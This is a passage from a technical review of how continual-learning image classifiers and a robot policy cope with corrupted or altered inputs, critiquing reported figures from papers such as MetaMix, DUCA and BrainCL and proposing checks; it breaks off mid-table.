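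MetaMix and AugMix both train with a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its outputs for an image and for altered copies of it differ. MetaMix weights this loss by $\lambda$. On task-incremental Split-CIFAR-10, its accuracy on corrupted images was 90.05% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 50.45% with $\lambda = 0$, the same as DER++ alone.

The way Wang and colleagues define the loss can explain the exact match. The ordinary term, which uses the labels, applies only to the unaltered images, so setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the altered copies from training and leaves plain DER++. The two results should therefore agree, and the supplement may repeat the baseline figure.

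The size of the jump, about 40 points, is harder to explain. It came from adding a term that compares an image with rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of itself, and none of those operations adds noise or blur. In ordinary training on ImageNet, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by only about nine points.

**A possible mismatch in preprocessing.** Before an image reaches a network, its pixel values are rescaled, usually by subtracting the training set's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the corrupted test images were rescaled differently from the training images, every one of them would have reached DER++ with values in a range it wasn't trained on. It could then fail equally on mild and severe corruptions, from the first task onwards and with any buffer size.

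The same mistake could explain the success of AugMix and MetaMix. If the program that made their altered copies rescaled those copies the same way as the corrupted test images, the consistency loss would have trained these two networks to handle both ranges. They might then do slightly better in the range used for the corrupted images. RandAugment used the same nine operations without that loss and reached only 54.39%, which suggests that varied training images alone were not enough.

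This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and other faults could produce a similar pattern. For example, the clean and corrupted figures may come from different experiments. Wang and colleagues report 93.9% on clean Split-CIFAR-10, which matches the 93.88% that Buzzega and colleagues had already published, but the figure in the supplement is 93.56%.

The code would quickly show whether the corruptions caused the near-chance accuracy, but neither the paper nor its supplement links to it. Someone could also check this simply by running clean images through the program that prepares the corrupted ones, with the corruption switched off. If DER++ still scored 50%, the corruptions would not be the cause. Until someone runs such a check, the near-chance figures are weak evidence about how fragile continual learners are.

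### Later tests of continual learners

In *Dual Cognitive Architecture*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2023) tested three replay methods, ER, DER++ and CLS-ER, on Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images and found a different pattern. They compared them with their own method, DUCA, which also learns from the outlines of objects. They applied 15 corruptions to the test images and averaged accuracy separately at each severity.

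They describe the three older methods as showing "a fast decline in accuracy as severity increases". They plot the results as curves without printing the values, so the exact robustness gap isn't available. But accuracy can only decline fast if it starts well above chance. In Wang and colleagues' class-incremental test on the same dataset, DER++ averaged 12.89% over the five severities. Even if it was at chance on severities 2 to 5, it could not have exceeded about 24% on severity 1, which leaves little room for a fast decline.

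The two experiments are similar enough for the disagreement to matter. Both used a ResNet-18 and the same task sequence, and both generally followed Buzzega and colleagues' settings for DER++. Gowda and colleagues used the smaller buffer, which lowers clean accuracy and should not make the network more robust.

DUCA had the highest accuracy at every severity, and Gowda and colleagues describe its accuracy as stable. Part of that lead may come from its higher accuracy on clean images, which was 70.04%, compared with 66.19% for CLS-ER, 64.88% for DER++ and 44.79% for ER. The clean figures for the older methods come from their original papers, so subtracting the corrupted-image accuracies from them would compare different trained networks.

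*Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (2024) compares several continual learners on 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. ADRM alters some stored images as an attacker would, to try to stop the network from memorising its small replay buffer. MEMO, which adds new network blocks as tasks arrive, was the most accurate method overall, but it performed poorly on natural noise and forgot more than ADRM did.

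**Corruption tests after each stage of learning.** Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-parametric Memory Consolidation*, used larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained the network on clean images in a class-incremental sequence and, after each stage, tested it on corrupted images of all the classes learned so far. They plotted accuracy over the sequence for Gaussian noise and frost, and also tested all 15 corruption types at two severities.

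The paper's own method, BrainCL, stores a heavily compressed code for each old image and, for each task, a small network that reconstructs the images from their codes. BrainCL first trains only the main network's classifier on a new task, keeping the rest of that network frozen. It then trains the whole main network on reconstructed images from both new and old tasks.

Every method lost accuracy under Gaussian noise and frost, and BrainCL did best. These results also appear only in graphs. The clean accuracies below, measured at the end of the sequence, show how much the methods already differed before any corruption.

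| Method | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| EWC | 10.9 |
| Replay | 39.6 |
| iCaRL | 48.2 |
| DER | 63.5 |
| BrainCL | 74.2 |
| All classes at once | 82.9 |

The DER in this table expands its network at every stage and is unrelated to DER++. BrainCL was almost 11 points more accurate than DER on clean images, so it could also be more accurate on corrupted images even if corruption reduced its accuracy just as much. Liu and colleagues call BrainCL significantly more robust, but supporting that claim requires comparing how far each method's accuracy fell as well as the final accuracies.

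BrainCL may also have an advantage unrelated to how well it retains earlier tasks, because it trains on images that have lost some detail. After compressing a task's images, it trains only on the reconstructions. Two of the test corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, also remove detail. Training the other methods on the same reconstructions would show how much this contributes to BrainCL's accuracy on corrupted images.

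**SACK with iCaRL.** The most recent test, by Kundargi and colleagues, covers only three corruption types and one continual learner, iCaRL. It uses class-incremental CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with a buffer of 2,000 images. At severities 1 and 3, adding SACK often raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3 to 5 points during most stages of the sequence.

On clean images, SACK raised iCaRL's final accuracy by 1.15 points, from 49.35% to 50.50%. The larger gain on corrupted images, roughly 3 to 5 points, suggests that SACK improves robustness more than ordinary accuracy. But the two gains are not directly comparable, because the clean-image figure is an average over three runs at the end of the sequence, and the corrupted-image figure is a rough summary of curves over many stages.

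Kundargi and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain at severity 5 to the poor quality of the images, which leaves both versions of iCaRL with little usable information. Their conclusion that SACK performs better across all corruptions and severities therefore overstates their result.

The corruption test covers only iCaRL, which may also overstate SACK's benefit. Kundargi and colleagues tried SACK with five continual learners on clean images, and iCaRL gained the most on class-incremental CIFAR-100. The other gains were 1.03 points for DER (here a simpler relative of DER++), 0.85 for DER++, and 0.02 or less for LwF and a prompt-based method. The corruption test does not show whether the methods that gained almost nothing on clean images would gain anything on corrupted ones.

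All the corruption tests described so far come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones. So does the small result from Tran and colleagues, whose LCA step added a little over 2 points on CIFAR-100-C to a system with a pretrained backbone. Even careful tests of this kind can give a poor estimate of how far an ordinary continual learner's accuracy falls. They are designed to show a difference between methods, so the older methods may get less attention, and their exact accuracies often go unreported.

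### How much of the fall comes from learning in sequence

*Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* (Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) provides a useful reference point for an ordinary network. It studies networks that receive the CIFAR-10 training set in chunks. The main experiments used eight chunks of 6,250 images, drawn at random from all ten classes, and the network could also use every earlier chunk.

Ramkumar and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks on 19 corruption types from CIFAR-10-C and averaged the results over the five severities. One network continued training from its previous weights whenever a new chunk of data arrived. The other restarted from random weights each time and trained on all the data available, so by the last chunk it was in effect a jointly trained network.

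| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from previous weights | 89.47 | 68.0 | 21.5 |
| Restarted with each chunk | 92.22 | 69.3 | 22.9 |

Both networks lost a little over 20 points of accuracy, a serious drop, but stayed far above chance. Their task, choosing among ten classes, was harder than the two-class task on which DER++ scored 50.5%. The share of above-chance accuracy that remained on corrupted images, $S$, was about 0.73 for the network that continued training and 0.72 for the one that restarted.

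If DER++ kept the same share of its clean accuracy on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10, which is 72.7%, it would score about 56% on corrupted images instead of the 12.9% that Wang and colleagues report. This estimate is rough, because a network trained on two classes at a time may not keep the same share. Still, for Wang and colleagues' figure to be right, continual learning would have to destroy almost all of the robustness that an ordinary ResNet-18 has, from the first task onward.

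In this experiment, continuing from old weights instead of starting fresh lowered accuracy by 2.75 points on clean images but only 1.3 points on corrupted ones, so the gap between the two was slightly smaller. LURE, the method that Ramkumar and colleagues propose, resets the less important weights before each new chunk of data and reached 74% on corrupted images. Three earlier methods that also reset or disturb the weights scored between 64.7% and 72%, so details of training can matter more than whether training continues or restarts.

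However, the experiment leaves out the forgetting that makes continual learning difficult, because every chunk contained all ten classes and the old images stayed available. It therefore does not rule out two problems that might arise when each task has separate classes and the buffer is small. The network might learn features that separate the current classes but fail under noise, or it might still recognize an old class in clean images but not in corrupted ones.

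The size of the drop is well established only for ordinary networks. A ResNet-18 loses a little over 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and a ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on ImageNet-C. Pretraining does not remove the problem, since even a frozen pretrained backbone can lose more than 40 points under severe noise. In the later tests, continual learners trained from random weights also lose accuracy on corrupted images, but the published figures are too few to show how much.

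Wang and colleagues infer that continual learning makes models more fragile, but they rely on the results that are in doubt, so the claim remains unproven. A direct test would compare DER++ on Split-CIFAR-10 with a jointly trained control at every severity, starting from clean images processed by the same program as the corrupted ones. This would take fairly little compute.

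## Why success on clean benchmarks does not carry over

The continual learner with the highest accuracy on clean images may be a poor choice for a camera whose images often contain fog, blur or noise. Researchers choose methods and settings by clean accuracy, but that accuracy does not determine which image features a network relies on, because different features can separate the same classes. Corruptions destroy some features more than others, so the chosen method may rely on features that corrupted images lack.

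The evidence about selection and features is fairly strong, but the evidence that corruptions destroy the features is weaker. Clean accuracy also predicts corrupted accuracy better than the argument implies.

### Choosing methods and settings

A continual learning method has many settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over each task and the weight of any term that protects earlier tasks. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) explain that researchers usually run the whole task sequence with many combinations of settings, then report the most accurate combination's results on that same sequence. Many papers even tune on the test images. A deployed learner meets its tasks only once, so nobody can tune it this way. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) also warns that published results may be "too ideal" for this reason.

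Cha and Cho tested how much this matters by tuning each method on one dataset and then applying the chosen settings to another with the same number of tasks. They tried 30 random combinations of settings per method, each with five class orders. The table shows final accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, for four methods that start from a pretrained model. The settings came from tuning on either 100 classes of bird photographs or the other 100 classes of ImageNet-R.

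| Method | Tuned on birds | Tuned on other ImageNet-R classes |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 80.40 | 80.70 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.73 | 72.84 |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.35 | 72.17 |
| EASE | 63.36 | 78.33 |

EASE ranked second of the six methods in this test when its settings were chosen on similar images, and last when they were chosen on images of birds. RanPAC was steady in this test but varied widely on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks usually get wrong. Over 20 tasks, it reached 62.95% accuracy there with settings chosen on birds, but averaged 38.53% with settings chosen on ImageNet-R. The standard deviation with the ImageNet-R settings was 31 points, so some runs must have collapsed.

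Cha and Cho used no corrupted images, and they trained each network on the same dataset they later tested it on. Their results therefore concern whether settings transfer, not whether a trained network can handle unfamiliar images. Still, if a ranking changes between two clean datasets, we cannot safely assume that it holds under corruption.

Selecting by clean accuracy can also discard changes that would help on corrupted images. When Gowda and colleagues added outline versions of the training images to DER++ with 200 stored images, its clean accuracy on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-100 fell from 29.60% to 24.40%. A researcher who selects by clean accuracy would drop the outlines without testing whether they made the network more robust.

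### What permuted and rotated MNIST test

Continual learning benchmarks that alter the images from task to task do not necessarily test robustness. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, with the pixels of each image shuffled in a fixed random order specific to the task. A network does well if it retains what it learned about each order. It trains on every order in the test, so it never has to handle an unfamiliar change.

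Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argue that permuted MNIST is too easy even as a test of forgetting. New situations in the world often look confusingly like old ones, whereas a newly shuffled digit looks like nothing the network has seen. The network is then unsure of its answer, and this protects its earlier learning. For each class $k$, the gradient of the loss at the output is

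$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Confident wrong answers produce the largest gradients and so the largest changes to the weights.

Farquhar and Gal checked this by measuring the entropy of a network's predictions early in its second task. Entropy is low when a network is confident in one class and high when it spreads its probability over several. It averaged 0.453 on permuted MNIST and 0.003 on Split MNIST, where the second task consisted of new digits. The new task's gradients in the final layer were also much smaller on permuted MNIST, which gives the penalty in a method such as EWC more influence. However, multiplying the penalty by up to 1,000 on Split MNIST did not help much, so gradient size is only part of the explanation.

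EWC had done well on permuted MNIST in earlier work, but on Split MNIST it retained only the last task when it had to choose among all ten digits. Farquhar and Gal recommend tests with more than two tasks, some resemblance between tasks, outputs that all tasks share, no task labels at test time and no unrestricted retraining on old tasks. These requirements all concern forgetting, so a benchmark can meet them without including any corrupted images.

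Farquhar and Gal do not discuss rotated MNIST, and their main objection to permuted MNIST applies less to it because a slightly rotated digit still resembles the original. But rotated MNIST, like permuted MNIST, tests a network only on changes it has trained on. Digits on a plain background also have little texture, so neither benchmark can show whether a network relies on texture.

Gowda and colleagues built DN4IL as a more realistic alternative. It has 100 classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches, and each style is a task. After training on all six, experience replay with 500 stored images had 27.6% accuracy on photographs, the first task, and 71.1% on the last. DN4IL is a harder test of retention than rotated MNIST, but here too the network has trained on every style in the test.

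### Similar clean accuracy from different features

The best evidence that clean accuracy leaves the choice of features open comes from Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, in *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2022). They used a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues had drawn in research on adversarial attacks. A feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

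$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images but no longer predicts the label under attack. Khan and colleagues used three versions of CIFAR-10: the standard images, and two sets altered to keep mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained five networks of the same design on nine class-incremental tasks in sequence, starting with two classes and adding one at a time. Each network had a buffer of 16,000 images and made 16 passes over each task. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

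| Training images | Replay buffer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 88.20 |
| Standard | Standard and robust | 85.99 |
| Robust | Standard and robust | 83.12 |
| Standard | Standard and non-robust | 82.72 |
| Non-robust | Standard and non-robust | 80.40 |

They then tested all five on the 19 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C. The network that trained on robust images was the most accurate on 12 types. The two networks with non-robust images in their training set or buffer were the least accurate on all 19. One of those two had scored 82.72% on clean images, only 0.4 points below the network trained on robust images, so their clean accuracies barely reflected the difference in their accuracy on corrupted images.

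Selecting a network by clean accuracy is also risky. On clean images, the standard network was 5 points more accurate than the network trained on robust images, but it was less accurate on 12 of the 19 corruption types.

Khan and colleagues report accuracy on corrupted images only as curves, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Every buffer also contained standard images, so no network learned from robust or non-robust features alone. A buffer of 16,000 images is almost a third of the training set, far more than most continual learners store. The experiment shows that the choice of features affects accuracy on corrupted images in a task sequence, but it is weak evidence about learners that store a few hundred images.

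In a follow-up study of forgetting, *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023) trained a replay network on a task sequence. They then rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to keep the features this network used, and trained other continual learners on the rebuilt images. On five tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.18% to 78.29% for plain replay and from 20.05% to 28.33% for EWC.

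In this follow-up, "robust" describes features that help a network retain its tasks, which may not survive noise or blur. The procedure also rebuilds images of all the learned classes after each task, so it needs earlier training images that a continual learner normally lacks. The gains support the idea that forgetting depends on the features a network learns, but they do not measure corruption robustness.

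### How well clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy

The main evidence that success on clean benchmarks does carry over comes from networks that learned all their classes at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many such networks in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test images usually had higher accuracy on shifted ones too. The correlation was strong across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training, but weaker for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Similarly, when Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with ResNet-50, better clean accuracy explained most of ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images.

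In most published tests of continual learners, methods that are more accurate on clean images are also more accurate on corrupted ones. DUCA and BrainCL were each the most accurate method in their own paper on both kinds of image. Even among the five networks in Khan and colleagues' study, the two with the lowest clean accuracy also did worst on corrupted images.

Accuracy on clean images is correlated with accuracy on corrupted ones, so a method that scores 20% on clean images is very unlikely to beat one that scores 70% when both are tested on foggy images. The correlation is less helpful for choosing between methods that are a few points apart, as is usual when a new paper claims an improvement. Factors that raise clean accuracy also do not always raise robustness by much. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested many image networks and found that larger models and larger training sets did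 not necessarily make networks more robust to corruptions.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, studied a related selection problem. They trained networks of three designs on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. For each network, they computed measures that required no corrupted images, including sharpness (how much the training loss rises after a small change to the weights) and the input gradient (how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image).

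Nakai and colleagues found that measures that predicted the gap between training accuracy and clean test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered test images. The altered images came from CIFAR-10-C and its companion set of perturbation sequences. Sharpness was among the more stable measures, while the results for others depended on the architecture. Measures of calibration, which compare a network's confidence with how often it is right, had a rank correlation of 0.355 with the CIFAR-10-C gap in one architecture but only 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two.

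They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. In the table, regret is 0 if a rule always picks the network with the smallest gap and 1 if it always picks the one with the largest.

| Rule for choosing a network | Average regret | Choices among the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by how far the weights moved in training | 0.132 | 58% |
| Input gradient | 0.135 | 65% |
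| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 20% |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 23% |

Clean validation accuracy did much better than chance and only slightly worse than the best rules, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Clean validation loss, computed on the same images, did no better than chance. Researchers who rely on clean data can therefore make quite different choices depending on whether they measure accuracy or loss.

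The network with the smallest gap is not necessarily the most accurate on corrupted images. Nakai and colleagues excluded networks with a high training loss, using a threshold they had not fixed in advance. Their networks learned all ten classes together, so the study does not test whether rankings of continual learning methods carry over.

The evidence suggests that clean accuracy can rule out weak methods but is unreliable for choosing among strong ones.

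### Causes that affect any image classifier

One proposed reason networks fail on corrupted images is that they rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues, whom Gowda and colleagues cite, found that networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, depend more on texture than on shape. Fur may be enough to distinguish cats from cars, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn the cat's outline. Blur and pixelation remove the fine detail of the fur, and noise covers it with a different pattern, but the outline often remains visible.

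Networks trained on stylised images provide some evidence for this explanation. Stylised images have the textures of paintings, which no longer reveal the class. Schneider and colleagues report that such training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 45.2%, recovering about 6 of the 37 points that the network loses to corruption. Part of the gain may come from more varied training images, so texture could account for fewer than 6 points.

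Learning tasks in sequence might make the problem worse. A network trained only to tell aeroplanes from cars can do well by checking for blue sky, and it does not need features that would also distinguish an aeroplane from a bird. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison with a jointly trained network.

Stored normalisation statistics cause another part of the loss. In a network with batch normalisation, each layer rescales a feature's values $z$ using a mean and standard deviation from training:

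$$\hat{z} = \frac{z - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}.$$

On clean images, the normalized features have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, which is the range later layers were trained on. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, which shifts the mean of many features and reduces their spread. The stored normalization statistics then no longer match the features, and the error passes on to every later layer.

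Schneider and colleagues tested this by recalculating the mean and standard deviation on corrupted images, without changing the network's weights. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, recovering almost a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. The same weights produced these extra correct answers once the scale was right, so the corruption cannot have destroyed the features behind them. This is clear evidence that corruption harms a network partly by changing the scale of features it can still use, and not only by removing features.

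Texture and normalisation seem to overlap as causes. Stylised training alone added 6.0 points and new normalisation statistics alone added 11.5, but the two together added 13.9, less than the 17.5 expected if the gains simply added up.

The stored statistics do not explain every failure. A large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did slightly worse with new statistics (47.3% mCE) than with its stored ones (45.7%). Networks that never store such statistics are only a little more robust. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics, had an mCE of 72.4%, compared with 76.7% for the usual version.

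Continual learning could add to the mismatch. Networks usually store these statistics as a running average that gives the most weight to recent training batches, so after the fifth task they mainly describe images from that task and the buffer. They may fit the first task's images poorly even without corruption. Schneider and colleagues tested only ordinary classifiers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

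### Causes specific to continual learning

Replay methods train repeatedly on a small set of stored images. In Split-CIFAR-10, each task has 10,000 training images, and Buzzega and colleagues made 50 passes over them. If a method draws one stored image for every new one, it draws from the buffer 500,000 times per task. With a buffer of 500 images, it uses each stored image about 1,000 times during a task, compared with 50 times for each new image.

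A network that replays the same stored photograph many times may learn to recognise it by details that other pictures of the class don't share. Those details would help little on new clean images and perhaps even less on noisy ones. Gowda and colleagues cite earlier work in which replay methods overfitted small buffers in this way. In their own comparison, enlarging the buffer from 200 to 500 images raised ER's clean accuracy on class-incremental Split-CIFAR-10 by about 13 points. Reduced overfitting could explain this gain, but so could the wider range of examples of each class in a larger buffer.

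There is little evidence from corrupted images on whether buffer overfitting matters. In *MetaMix*, a buffer six times as large made almost no difference to DER++. This would count against buffer overfitting, but those results are in doubt. The experiment by Khan and colleagues shows only that a large buffer is not enough to make a network robust. A more informative test would compare the robustness gap on stored images with the gap on other training images of the same classes. If overfitting matters, the gap should be smaller on the stored images.

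Class-incremental learners also tend to favour the classes they learned most recently, because those classes supply most of the latest training images. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a bird, a class learned three tasks ago, a score of 5.0 for "bird" and 4.8 for "truck", a more recent class. If fog lowers the score for "bird" by 0.5 and does not change the score for "truck", the network answers "truck". A network without the bias might score "truck" at 2.0 and would still answer "bird" in the fog. Both networks are correct on the clean photograph, so clean accuracy does not show the difference.

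Gowda and colleagues measured the bias on clean images after training on Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images. They averaged the probability each network assigned to each task's classes. The five tasks are equally common in the test, so an unbiased network would assign each about 0.2. ER and DER++ assigned most of the probability to the last task. CLS-ER was less skewed, and DUCA came closest to an even split.

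DUCA was also the most accurate on corrupted images, which fits the idea that the bias makes old classes fragile. But DUCA differs from the other methods in several ways, such as its use of object outlines, and CLS-ER's accuracy still fell quickly as corruption became more severe, even though its bias was smaller. Gowda and colleagues did not measure how narrowly the old classes outscored the others. A simple test would be to lower the scores of the newest classes by a fixed amount after training and check whether accuracy on the old classes rises more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

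## Whether retaining a task also retains its robustness

Retention is how much of a task's accuracy remains at the end of the task sequence, compared with just after the network learned it. Robustness is how close the network's accuracy on corrupted images is to its accuracy on clean images at a single moment. In principle, a network could have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

| | Recognises corrupted images | Fails on corrupted images |
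|---|---|---|
| Retains earlier tasks | A separate network for each task, trained with strong augmentation and never changed afterwards | A separate network for each task, trained only on clean images |
| Forgets earlier tasks | One network that trains on each task in turn with strong augmentation and no protection against forgetting | One network that trains on each task in turn on clean images, with no protection |

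The network in the lower left cell recognises ships in fog just after learning ships, but it no longer recognises birds in any weather.

### A frozen feature extractor

A frozen feature extractor computes the same features $\phi(x)$ from an image $x$ regardless of which tasks the network learns later. In task-incremental learning, each task can also keep its own classifier unchanged. Every accuracy $A(k,i,c,s)$ then stays constant once the network has learned the task, so the forgetting of robustness (the fall in the task's corrupted accuracy) is exactly zero.

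However, freezing the features does not bring $\phi(x+\delta)$ any closer to $\phi(x)$ when a corruption adds $\delta$ to the image. For example, the frozen prototype classifier that fell from 86.3% to 40.5% under strong noise retains its weakness to noise along with everything else it learned.

In class-incremental learning, accuracy on corrupted images can fall over the sequence even when the features stay fixed. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat lies at distance 1 from the cat prototype, and a noisy copy lies at distance 3. If a later class has a prototype at distance 2 from both images, the classifier will misclassify the noisy copy but not the clean photograph. A classifier given all the classes at once would make the same mistake, so the order of learning does not cause the error.

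Freezing the feature extractor has a drawback when its features were learned from only part of the data. *PASS++* (2024), which introduces a method that stores class averages instead of old images, tested a frozen extractor on CIFAR-100 and found that it did well on old classes but poorly on new ones.

Some methods nearly freeze a network's features, though they aren't designed to. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which networks learned 500 clean ImageNet classes and then more classes in five stages, each with its own corruption. Retraining only the classifier after each stage measured how useful the features were. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.1% for AFC, a method that limits changes to important features, and from 67.3% to 79.3% for DER, the expanding network. AFC's features gained little from the later stages, so any weakness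 to corruption they had after the first stage could easily last to the end.

### Why the two might go together

The best argument for a link is that retention and robustness share causes, such as general features. A network that recognises a bird by its outline can reuse that feature for later animals, so later training is less likely to overwrite it, and the outline also stays recognisable under a good deal of blur. Kundargi and colleagues found gains with SACK on both clean and mildly corrupted images, which fits this idea because SACK only changes how often each new class appears early in training.

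Flat minima are another possible cause. When training on a task ends near a minimum of its loss $L$, a later change $\Delta$ to the weights $w$ raises that loss by about

$$L(w+\Delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a flat minimum the entries of $H$ are small, so the same change does less harm and the network forgets less.

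Flatness should help with corrupted images too, because a change to the image has the same effect as a change to the first layer's weights $W$:

$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big)x.$$

Corrupting an image changes the signals reaching the rest of the network in the same way as keeping the image clean and altering the weights. A network that tolerates changes to its weights should therefore tolerate some noise. However, the equivalent weight change differs from image to image, and the argument holds only for small changes, while severity 5 corruptions are not small. In Nakai and colleagues' experiments on ordinary classifiers, scaled sharpness was among the better predictors of a small gap on CIFAR-10-C.

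Averaging weights over many training steps tends to find flatter regions of the loss, so it might help with both retention and robustness. The results for DUCA and CLS-ER support this idea only weakly. When Gowda and colleagues removed the averaged network from DUCA, its clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10 fell from 70.04% to 64.61%. Removing the network that learns from outlines lowered accuracy by less than a point, so averaging contributed far more to retention. But CLS-ER has two averaged networks, and it still lost accuracy quickly as corruption became more severe. The outlines may explain why DUCA's accuracy was steadier, although Gowda and colleagues did not test the reduced versions on corrupted images.

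### Why they might come apart

Replay usually rehearses clean images, so its loss penalises a network for changing its predictions on the stored photographs but not on foggy versions of them.

Later training can leave a classifier's score on a stored image unchanged but make it misclassify a noisy copy. For example, a classifier with two weights labels a two-pixel image $x$ "bird" if $w \cdot x$ is positive. The stored bird is $x = (1, 0)$ and the weights are $w = (1, 0)$, so the score is 1. Later training changes the weights to $(1, -3)$. The stored bird still scores 1, so replaying it reveals no drop in performance. A noisy copy, $(1, 0.5)$, scored 1 before the change and scores −0.5 after it.

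Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, treat this as two separate conditions on the change $\Delta W$ to a layer's weights. If $X$ holds an old task's images and $X^l$ holds the signals those images send into layer $l$, the conditions are

$$X^l\,\Delta W = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W = 0.$$

If every layer meets the first condition, the network's outputs on the old images stay the same. The second condition also preserves how those outputs respond to small changes in the images. In the two-pixel example, the change $(0, -3)$ meets the first condition but not the second.

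Fully meeting the second condition can restrict learning too much. In a one-layer network, no weight could change, so the network could learn nothing new. Ru and colleagues therefore protect only the most important directions, and their method requires a network already trained to be less sensitive to small changes.

In their experiments, training on later tasks easily erased robustness to adversarial attacks on earlier tasks. The loss may be smaller for corruptions, because an attacker can aim $\delta$ in exactly the direction where the weights have changed most. For a linear score on a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, random noise of the same size would typically have about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or one fifty-fifth, of the effect. However, actual corruptions are often much larger than attacks, and blur and fog are not random.

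Retaining earlier tasks and building robustness can also conflict during training. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) found on Split-CIFAR-10 that training against adversarial attacks made replay methods forget earlier classes faster.

A network uses many of the same weights to recognize a bird in a clean image and in a foggy one, which weakens the case that retaining a task is separate from retaining its robustness. Rehearsing clean images must protect some of what the network needs to recognize foggy ones, but only experiments can show how much.

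### A robot policy on original and altered scenes

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*. They took Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, and trained it on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up a bowl from different places, and in Object, it puts different groceries in a basket. The Goal suite has different goals in one setting, and LIBERO-10 varies everything.

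Pi0 learned the ten tasks of each suite in sequence. Half of every training batch came from a replay buffer, which held 1,000 frames from each earlier task. This set-up follows Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), who found in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* that Pi0 forgot almost nothing with replay, while three small models trained from scratch forgot much more.

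After each task, Ruiz and colleagues tested Pi0 on all the tasks it had learned so far, first in the original scenes and then in LIBERO-Plus, which alters those scenes in seven ways. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the altered scenes in *LIBERO-Plus* and tested a Pi0 trained on LIBERO without a task sequence. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The figures for newly learned tasks are averages over Ruiz and colleagues' four suites.

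| Scene | What changes | Newly learned task | Pi0 without a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sensor noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle | 0.43 | 0.16 |
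| Language | A reworded instruction | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Robot | The arm's starting position | 0.24 | 0.07 |

To measure forgetting, Ruiz and colleagues averaged the drop in a task's success rate $R$ over all later stages, and then over the $N = 10$ tasks:

$$\text{NBT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{N-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{N}\big[R(i,i) - R(k,i)\big].$$

This is negative backward transfer (NBT), so a positive value means forgetting. The last task counts as zero.

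| Suite | Original scenes, when learned | Original scenes, forgetting | Altered scenes, when learned | Altered scenes, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
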